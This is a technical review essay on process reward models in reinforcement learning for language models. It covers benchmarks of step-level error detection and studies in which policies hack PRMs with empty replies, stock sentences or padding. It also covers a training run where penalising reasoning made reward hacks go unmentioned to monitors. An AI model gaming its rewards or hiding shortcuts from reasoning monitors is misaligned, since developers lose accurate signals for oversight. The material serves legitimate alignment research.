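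The coverage condition limits how much more often the new policy may take an action in a given state than the old policy did in the recorded data. Suppose the new policy makes each of 20 independent choices twice as often as the old one. The ratio for any single choice is 2, but for the complete sequence it is 2^20, or about a million. The result was surprising because the theorem depends on the single-choice ratio.

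Language models lose most of this benefit. A chess position can arise from several orders of moves, but a language model's state is all the text so far, which only one sequence of steps can produce. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two ratios are then essentially the same. The bound may therefore be too large to guarantee anything useful, for step rewards as well as outcome rewards. The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, while RLVR samples new rollouts throughout training.

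The theorem assumes that each total is the exact sum of the true step rewards, which is its main limitation when the verifier is unreliable. More data could average out random errors, since the expected reward for a rollout would still be f + J × R. But if a verifier systematically accepts a certain trick, the method will attribute the extra reward to the steps that contain the trick. The theorem is therefore an argument against paying for step labels that describe the same reward as a sound verifier, but it does not apply to labels that contain evidence the verifier lacks.

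Jia and colleagues also compare two ways of turning outcomes into step rewards. One uses the chance of success after a step, and the other uses the change in that chance, which is the advantage function that Setlur and colleagues call progress. They prove that rewarding the exact advantage function of any policy leads to the same best policy as the outcome reward, so it can serve as a PRM. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy.

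Suppose a solver picks each of two openings half the time. After the routine opening, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next. After the unusual opening, it succeeds 10% of the time, because it rarely picks the one continuation that always works. Its overall success rate is 35%.

| | Routine opening | Unusual opening and the right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of success | 0.6 | 1 |
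| Sum of the solver's chances after each step | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Sum of the changes | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

Rewarding the chances favours the routine opening, while rewarding the changes favours the path that always succeeds.

The same theorem implies that a PRM of this kind cannot correct a faulty verifier. If success means that the verifier accepts the result, rewarding the exact changes leads to the policy whose results the verifier accepts most often, even if it does so by exploiting the verifier's errors.

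### How accurately models judge steps

A PRM with labels from another source avoids this problem if it can judge steps accurately. The usual test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which a model looks for the first wrong step in a solution. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise located the errors in its 3,400 solutions, which came from 12 open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

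The benchmark contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. An accurate answer checker would accept all of them, so they show directly whether a PRM adds information. The table below pools Zhang and colleagues' results for the four sets of problems.

| PRM | Source of its training labels | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 4% |
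| EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit PRM | Verdicts on whole solutions | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | People | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, confirmed by a judge model | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, confirmed by a judge model | 66% |

The first and third PRMs started from the same model, so the difference between 4% and 33% comes from their training data. This is the clearest evidence that a PRM trained on an answer checker's verdicts tends to miss the errors the checker misses. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the datasets also contain different solutions. Even the best PRM missed a third of the errors.

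In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the same solutions and changed only the labels. Replacing Monte Carlo labels with a judge model's raised the PRM's F1 on all of ProcessBench from 40.1 to 46.5. The PRM trained on human labels scored even higher, with less than a third as many solutions. It also did best on the two olympiad-level sets, although its training problems all came from MATH.

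Step labels still mattered in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a method that beat an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2% on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on much more step-level data, remained the best overall, while a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

High scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from mathematical olympiads held in 2024 or later. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Most problems were open-ended, so a model could not just compare the final answer with one it remembered.

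The table gives F1 scores. Guessing at random would score 50 on both Hard2Verify tasks.

| Model | ProcessBench, first error | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general model | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, general model | – | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5, general model | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |

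The weaker general models failed because they accepted nearly every step. In one case, a verifier accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. A PRM that did the same would add little to a verifier that already accepts too much. GPT-5 did far better than the PRMs, so the case for using a general model instead of a trained PRM is even stronger for hard proofs.

Pandit and colleagues also tested two ways of using more computation for checking. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-20B's step-level score from 59.7 to 70.9, but a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks brought no meaningful gain. ScalePRM did benefit from majority votes on its labels. Voting can correct occasional errors, but not an error the model makes every time.

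When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, each usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A verifier may therefore not need to be as capable as the policy it checks. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, so using the same model as policy and judge is risky.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on particular kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted errors into correct PRM800K solutions, producing a benchmark with 83,456 step labels. The best open PRM, again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2 overall, compared with 83.8 for people. It averaged 73.9 on errors such as false statements and contradictions but scored only 58.8 on circular reasoning and 50.4 on redundant steps. Failing to detect redundant steps matters in training, since a policy can pad its solutions with them to collect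 more reward. Inserted errors may differ from those models make themselves, so the scores are better evidence of relative weaknesses than of accuracy in use.

### Errors in independent labels

Labels that do not come from the verifier contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi, citing *DeepSeekMath*, put the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%. That rate is high, but such errors do less damage than errors inherited from the verifier if they fall on solutions the verifier judges correctly.

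Experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. For the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on where the first error was only 47.8% of the time. When they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators, and they discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most disputed cases.

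Agreement between models can identify easier cases. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about audio, had two people review 200 traces whose steps several language models had labeled identically. The reviewers agreed on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time. This supports using agreement between models as a filter, but it provides little evidence about accuracy on traces where the models disagreed.

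Human labels may also depend on the same answer key as the checker. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that is incorrect or must be undone before the solution can succeed. They removed about 20% of the data because annotators agreed too rarely or had flagged the problem as ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues also gave annotators reference solutions, because even doctoral students hesitated without them. A checker's formatting faults don't affect these labels, but a wrong reference can mislead both the checker and the annotator.

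Problem difficulty is another source of shared errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without a reference answer that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a PRM also fails mainly on the hardest problems, the two will often be wrong together, even though their labels came from different sources. Multiplying their error rates, such as 10% × 20% = 2%, would then underestimate how often both are wrong.

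### Consistent but unfounded steps

A PRM can also give high scores to reasoning that is consistent but untrue. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the input to two families of reward models, one of which included an outcome reward model. Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, so that the solution no longer matched, changed the scores much more.

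Removing the question from the PRM's input also had little effect on selection. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% on four mathematics benchmarks without selection. The average rose to 66.5% when a PRM chose one of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when the PRM chose without seeing the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models reward coherence more than they check whether the solution answers the question. A milder interpretation is possible, because a written solution often repeats enough of the problem that the model doesn't need the question separately. The results with changed numbers also show that the models compare the question with the solution when they have both. Still, a model that can score a solution without the question may miss a solution that quietly changes the problem, as many of the flawed solutions that OPV flagged did.

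The same weakness appears when a model has to base its reasoning on documents. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a model to search Wikipedia in several steps before answering a question. They sampled 128 responses per question from an untrained policy and used different PRMs to pick the best. The answers chosen by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and VersaPRM, a PRM for several subjects, got worse as the number of candidates grew and were often worse than a majority vote. Kim and colleagues suggest that these PRMs gave high scores to plausible reasoning that the retrieved documents did not support.

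According to Kim and colleagues, earlier methods for training search agents scored each step against the final answer, which rewards a useless search if the agent happens to answer correctly. PRO-Step instead trains a PRM on labels from QwQ-32B, which judges whether each step is logically valid and whether the documents support it. Labelling continues after a wrong step, since the agent can recover by searching again.

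The method then builds a tree of possible steps and scores each one as

value = average score of the search below the step + α × PRM verdict

where the verdict is 0 or 1 and α sets its weight. The policy learns to prefer the better of two steps from the same point. The policy's answers matched the reference exactly on 34.5% of questions across five benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues removed the PRM and scored steps only by their final answers, the share fell to 32.7%.

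The gain is modest, but it comes from a controlled comparison in which the PRM's judgments added something that the final answers did not. PRO-Step still depends partly on the reference answers, because it uses them to score completed searches in the tree. Its benchmarks also measure only answers, so they do not show how many unsupported steps remained.

To check the labels, Kim and colleagues compared 500 of them with the judgments of Claude Opus 4.7. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial agreement, but it leaves many disputed steps, and two language models can make the same mistake.

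### Comparing errors on the same rollouts

A more direct test would run a verifier and several PRMs on the same rollouts. People or a trusted check would establish which answers and steps are right. The PRMs should start from the same model and train on the same solutions, but differ in whether their labels come from the verifier, people or an unrelated judge model.

The most informative result would be the share of the verifier's false positives that each PRM also accepts. If a PRM accepts 20% of all wrong rollouts and about 20% of the wrong rollouts that the verifier accepted, their errors are close to independent. If it accepts 80% of the latter, it mostly repeats the verifier's mistakes. The same comparison for false negatives would show whether the PRM can recover right answers that the verifier rejects. The ProcessBench solutions with right answers and wrong steps come closest to such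 a test, but they cover only flawed reasoning that an outcome verifier doesn't check, not wrong answers that it accepts.

The rollouts should come from several stages of training. An untrained policy may rarely produce responses that exploit the verifier, so a test on its rollouts alone could make a PRM look independent of the verifier even if both would accept the same exploit later in training.

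## Whether a process reward model survives being optimised against

A PRM can rank a fixed set of solutions well and still be a bad reward. A benchmark such as ProcessBench contains errors that models happened to make. A policy in training keeps writing new solutions, and each update makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. Over time, the policy drifts towards solutions that the PRM overrates.

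Part of the problem already appears in best-of-N selection. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, consider a reward model that accepts every right response and a share α of wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability p, the chance of selecting a right response approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

as N grows. With p = 0.25 and α = 0.2, the limit is 0.625, however many responses the policy samples. False negatives impose no such limit and only increase the number of samples needed. Open PRMs tend to err in the more harmful direction. On the inserted errors of PRMBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. By training a PRM to rank correct steps above plausible wrong ones, Agrawal and colleagues cut the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69% to 47%.

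Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, so α stays the same. During training, α can rise as the policy learns which wrong solutions the PRM accepts.

### Training on PRM scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether two families of open PRMs survive being optimised against. They used the last score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM because it estimates the chance of success, and the lowest score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B because it is meant to detect the first error.

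They first edited solutions from ProcessBench. A good PRM should ignore a change of wording and sharply mark down a solution that no longer makes sense. The table gives the average score change for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
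| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing did not affect either PRM's scores, which is the desired result. Invented assumptions barely changed Skywork's scores. They brought Qwen's scores close to zero for many solutions but hardly changed them for others. The result for unrelated questions is unclear, because the paper's text says Skywork penalises them and Qwen misses them, while the averages suggest the opposite. Token strings optimised to fool a PRM worked very well on a smaller Skywork model but poorly on the two larger PRMs.

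Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so a PRM that checks for errors would not penalise it.

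The policy trained with Skywork still wrote elaborate solutions. To test whether its reasoning had improved, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, but the rephrased versions averaged only 0.472. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain (43%), which the researchers attribute to style. The remaining 57% is not necessarily due to better reasoning, because accuracy had hardly moved and any gain from a longer chain of false claims would also survive rephrasing.

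This was a small experiment on very hard problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 4% is about one of them, and the policy had almost no correct solutions to learn from. It could raise its reward mainly by writing wrong solutions that scored better. Similarly, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies against seven judge models and saw exploitation only on problems that the policy seldom solved, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded response in its group. The AIME experiment therefore shows that a policy can hack these PRMs, but hacking may be slower on problems of a difficulty better suited to the policy.

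### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used about 8,000 more manageable problems from MATH. They blame much of the hacking on the common practice of summing the scores from each step onward. Their method, PURE, instead gives each step the lowest score from that step onward:

credit for step t = min(r_t, …, r_n)

This applies up to and including the worst step. Later steps get zero, because they cannot change the minimum.

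Suppose the policy begins the pens problem with two remarks about how to proceed and then gets the product wrong. The PRM in this example can give negative scores, as PURE's does.

| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First find how many pens the shop bought. | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Then subtract the pens it returned. | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 12 × 8 = 86 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
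| 86 − 20 = 66 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Ignoring baselines, summing the step scores rewards the remarks and penalises the calculation, so the policy learns to comment on the problem without solving it. It also rewards longer solutions. Five more remarks scoring 0.9 each would raise the total from 1.3 to 5.8 but leave the minimum at −0.6.

In the runs with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The policy's average on five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in a blog post on the project that they chose the minimum score instead of the product because a product cannot handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

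PURE needs little new code. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights summing to 1, and the usual program then adds up the results. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the wrong product in the example gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained one policy with the PRM alone, one with answer checks alone, and one with the PRM plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the five benchmarks.

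| Policy | Before training | PRM alone | Answer checks alone | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. The 53.3% score is less impressive than it looks because it depends on one small set of competition problems, AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0% for that policy. For the other two policies, the combination still led by at least 2.5 points on those four benchmarks.

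These scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which matters because every run with the PRM alone ended in reward hacking. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot take into account that nothing follows.

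Using the lowest step score as the reward makes this exploit more rewarding. A correct pens solution might have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, so its minimum is 0.7. If the policy stops after the two opening remarks, the minimum is 0.8. Dropping steps from the end of a solution can never lower its minimum, so the rule protects against padding but not against stopping early. The Qwen PRM in *Reward Under Attack* also used the lowest score, and the policy trained on it collapsed in the same way.

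Small changes to the training algorithm produced other hacks. When the researchers compared each response with the average step score of the others, responses with many steps were at a disadvantage, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

### How the labels change the hack

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested a PRM trained without labels in the same kind of training. To train the PRM, they gave a language model a solution with a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the error. The probabilities the model assigned to these signs measured how plausible the proposal was. The model assessed about 13 solutions together, which made its judgments more reliable. The PRM learned to propose the positions the model rated most plausible.

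For comparison, the researchers trained a second PRM from the same model on the same solutions, but with PRM800K's human labels. They then used each PRM as the only reward in PURE, with three runs of 532 steps per policy.

| Policy | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 30 steps | Hacked after about 100 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 steps | No hacking seen |
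| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking seen |

The policies also hacked the two PRMs differently. With the human-labelled PRM, they ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies. With the other PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct step and stopped. For instance, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it only wrote out the two cases, and the PRM gave this reply a score of 0.99.

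To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning on the labels that the unsupervised one produced. The policy then packed a full solution into one long step, a much less harmful hack than the empty replies, which did not recur. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the PRM learned from them, although the researchers could not say which feature of the labels matters.

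Accuracy at finding errors did not predict resistance to hacking. The unsupervised PRM averaged an F1 of only about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng's team used, yet it was not hacked in any of its runs with the two mathematical policies. Both policies also improved, and the smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on answer checks. But 532 steps is a short run, and a longer one might still have ended in hacking.

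### Searching for exploits in advance

Since benchmark scores are a poor guide, developers could attack a PRM before they train on it. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, did this with a search that keeps the most successful attack of each type rather than the most successful overall. They started from correct solutions to grade-school problems and looked for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the PRM's score. The search covered five types of edit, such as confident conclusions and extra "verification" steps, and five amounts of added or changed text for each type.

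When the researchers averaged the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, they found 44 such exploits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. With the lowest score instead of the average, they found one. The explanation is simple arithmetic. Adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average of r changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

Four filler steps that average 0.95 therefore raise a four-step solution that averages 0.7 by 0.125. Meaningless padding also worked in a control experiment, so the filler doesn't have to be deceptive. Adding steps alone can't raise the minimum step score, but rewriting the worst step can. On harder MATH-500 problems, the search found 19 exploits against the minimum, but none raised the score by more than 0.020.

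These results are consistent with PURE's on padding. They provide little evidence about the hack that ended PURE's runs, since none of the five main edit types truncated a solution. Shihab and Afrin did not train a policy, so it is unclear how many of the exploits a policy would find. Their search did no better than trying random edits or all 25 combinations, which suggests that a basic stress test need not be elaborate.

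### Judge models under the same pressure

Hacking is a reason to prefer an outcome verifier over a PRM only if the outcome verifier is harder to hack. Rule-based answer checkers usually are, because they accept so few wrong answers. Judge models lack this advantage, and policies have learned to pass them with stock openings or empty answers. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent fooled a judge by filling its outputs with increasingly complex code.

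As with PRMs, accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to which judges survive optimisation. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy learned to exploit a judge that had better precision and recall than the general model it was trained from. In a similar run, a verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning showed no sign of being hacked. Some PRM developers nevertheless hope that written reasoning will make PRMs harder to hack. Cheng's team suggests that a PRM that writes a critique might notice an empty reply, which the team's own classifier missed. But policies also hacked critique-writing PRMs in *ScalePRM* and in experiments by Ghimire and colleagues.

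Lyu and colleagues predicted which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit by multiplying the rate at which the untrained policy produced each trick by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right trick in only six. They had to teach the policy the tricks before it would exploit any. Without this step, fewer than 20 of about 175,000 responses contained a trick, and three training runs against the most vulnerable judge ended without exploitation. PRMs may be at greater risk, because an untrained policy can usually write a vague opening sentence without being taught.

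Another disadvantage of PRMs is that they have to accept unfinished work, since the solution is incomplete at every step but the last. A judge that compares an answer with a reference can reject an empty reply because it contains no answer. In *ScalePRM*, policies without format rules hacked the PRMs within 100 training steps, while a reward model that judged only the final result lasted until about step 400. This suggests that policies can hack both kinds of learned reward, and that PRMs probably need more protection.

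### Length and format rules

The simplest protection is to withhold the reward from any response in the wrong format. Requiring exactly one final answer would rule out empty replies, birthday wishes and solutions that stop after the first step. A policy could still guess an answer after one safe step, but that is easier to detect.

Rules work against exploits that somebody has already seen. Adding a style check to the judge in *Gaia2* stopped the agent's trick from working. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model rewarded for its critiques learned to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the judge to look for repetition. Cheng's team had less success when the policy in one run began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The team withheld the answer reward from responses with repeated text, but the policy learned to repeat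 itself in different words.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate the search for new rules. At intervals during training, a language model reads the policy's rollouts and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model, acting as a judge, applies the penalties to every rollout. In counselling and creative writing, the policy could be trained for longer before quality declined. The reward models scored human preferences rather than steps, so the method still needs to be tested with PRMs. It also relies on both additional language models to recognise bad behaviour.

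### Retraining the PRM

Developers can also train the PRM on the exploits. When Shihab and Afrin did so, the share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, but the worst remaining exploit still raised the score about two-thirds as much as before. Similarly, the hardened judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) almost never accept a known set of trick answers, but new searches have found answers that fool other hardened judges.

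A single repair may not last, because the policy keeps changing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, a method that trains the policy and the reward model together. Doing this with a PRM would require correct labels for the policy's latest solutions throughout the run. If the labels come from a judge that shares the PRM's weaknesses, the PRM will learn to approve the exploits. Developers could also use labels from people or a trusted check directly as the reward, if there are enough of them.

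### Mixing in verified rewards

In PURE, answer checks on only 800 of 8,000 problems kept training stable for all 500 steps. Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture with their human-labelled PRM, but all three policies still hacked the PRM. In one run, hacking started earlier with the answer checks than without them.

The size of the two rewards suggests why checking answers on a tenth of the problems may not be enough. In those runs, an empty reply earned about 0.65 from the PRM. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 from the PRM and is right half the time. The answer checks add 0.5 to its average reward on the problems that have them, but only 0.05 averaged over all problems. Its total is 0.45, so the empty reply still earns more reward. A PRM that gave empty replies less credit would need less correction, which may be why the mixture worked for Cheng's team.

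The weight of the PRM matters too. When Cheng's team doubled it, training collapsed at step 365, in only five updates, despite the answer checks. This was the run with the repetitive solutions, which the answer checker had accepted because their final answers were right. VeriGate instead limits the PRM's influence with a gate, but a policy can still exploit the PRM on prompts where the gate opens.

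### Stopping early

In most of the hacked runs, the PRM helped at first. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, kept this early gain by phasing the PRM out. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using an outcome score for the finished work and a judge model's scores for each turn. Like DM-PRM, their method adds a weighted step-level advantage to the outcome advantage. The weight, λ, stayed at 0.5 in one run and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another. The table shows the policies' average score on all tasks, their score on the longest type of task, and the share of attempts that hit a limit before the agent finished.

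| Training | All tasks | Longest tasks | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome score only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With a fixed λ, the agent kept looking at footage and calling tools, which earned good turn scores, but it often never delivered a result. The outcome score fell after update 30 while the turn scores kept rising. Every rollout also had an outcome reward, so mixing the two signals was not enough to prevent this here. Phasing out the turn scores gave the best results, with most of the advantage on the longest tasks.

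Zhao and colleagues trained each policy for only 50 updates, and they chose when to phase out the PRM only after the first run had gone wrong. Another developer would not know the right moment in advance. Similarly, the PURE researchers could identify their best checkpoints only because they measured accuracy on problems with known answers.

Developers can spot some hacks without knowing the correct answers. In the runs by Gadetsky's team, response length dropped suddenly when the policy began to write empty replies, so a developer could stop the run then. But the Skywork-trained policy in *Reward Under Attack* wrote elaborate wrong solutions, which a length check might not catch. To stop such a run in time, developers need a small set of problems with trustworthy answers, or people to read samples of the policy's work. They can do this for a few hundred problems even when they can't check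 every rollout.

### A more decisive experiment

The policies in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred updates. Larger policies might rely less on exploits because they can solve more problems correctly, or they might find exploits that smaller ones miss. In short runs, a defence that delays hacking until after the run ends also looks the same as one that prevents it.

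A better experiment would train a much larger policy for thousands of updates on problems it can sometimes solve. Separate runs would each take their reward from one source: a PRM, a judge model or an accurate answer checker. Each defence would also get its own run with the PRM. The researchers would repeat every run with several random seeds.

Throughout training, researchers would record a trusted measure that plays no part in the reward or in the choice of checkpoint. For mathematics, this could combine hidden answer checks with experts' readings of sampled solutions, since answer checks alone would miss a decline in reasoning. The main results would be the step at which the reward and the trusted measure diverge, and the quality of the final policy rather than the best one reached during training. If a PRM's reward tracked the trusted measure for as long as the answer checker's did, that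 would cast serious doubt on DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable. If every defence only delayed the divergence, developers would have reason to use PRMs briefly, or only for selection and filtering.

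## Whether to reward a model's private reasoning

Reward hacking makes a policy worse at its task. Using a PRM to score the reasoning that a model writes before it answers adds another risk, that training will change what the model writes without changing what it does. This reasoning is useful evidence for a developer with an unreliable verifier because it sometimes shows how a wrong answer passed the check. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI reports that the reasoning of one of its frontier models often spelled out a plan to subvert the task. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, was very effective at spotting reward hacking by reading this reasoning during a training run.

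### Three things called a step

The word "step" covers three different targets of reward:

- *A line of the solution shown to the user*, such as "12 × 8 = 86" in the pens problem.
- *An action in the world*, such as buying a product on a shopping site.
- *A line of private reasoning*, such as "the tests check only one input, so I can return that value", which a coding model writes before it presents its program.

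Most PRM studies scored solutions, and private reasoning has had much less attention. PRM800K and Math-Shepherd label lines of mathematics, and PURE and VeriGate reward them. In those studies, the policy's working and answer were a single text. DM-PRM, ProVer and MONA score actions. OPV starts from private reasoning, but its verifier reads only a summary of it.

Training that improves only the wording of a proof still gives the reader a clearer proof. But a monitor reads private reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer, so rewording that hides a shortcut makes the reasoning less useful to the monitor, even if every remaining line is true. Evidence that PRMs improve solutions is therefore not enough to show that developers should apply them to private reasoning.

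### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

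These percentages measure different things. If there were 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the solution features, 126 at the end, unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have indicated a large improvement while hacking was increasing.

An example shows why such a penalty has this effect. Suppose a coding policy produces eight rollouts, and the tests accept both honest solutions and shortcuts. The developer subtracts 0.5 from a rollout's reward when its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

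| Rollouts | Reward from tests | Penalty | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest solutions | 1 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Two honest attempts that fail | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Two shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Two shortcuts not mentioned | 1 | 0 | +0.90 |

A shortcut that the policy doesn't mention in its reasoning is reinforced as strongly as an honest solution. If the developer could detect shortcuts from the code and penalised all four, each shortcut would get an advantage of 0 and each honest solution +1.41. The penalty works only if it depends on what the policy did.

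Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the affected run. The comparison concerns mentions, so it does not establish that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which a faulty reward alone can produce. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model.

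Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. DeepSeek did not score R1-Zero's reasoning either, but its reason was doubts about process reward models.

### Outcome rewards change reasoning too

GRPO changes a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't evaluate it, because GRPO also reinforces the reasoning in successful rollouts. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that training with such a reward can favour motivated reasoning.

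*GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions from documents. Rewarding only the answers improved them but lowered a score for how well the documents supported the model's written reasoning steps, from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a PRM that scored this support improved both the answers and the steps.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that write private reasoning. On questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that the article supported 67.4% of the time, but the article supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6% of responses. Many of the unsupported sentences were incidental, but even when only the sentences most relevant to the answer were judged, just 39% of responses had no unsupported claims. Training with GRPO on answers alone made the answers more faithful to the article and the reasoning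 less faithful.

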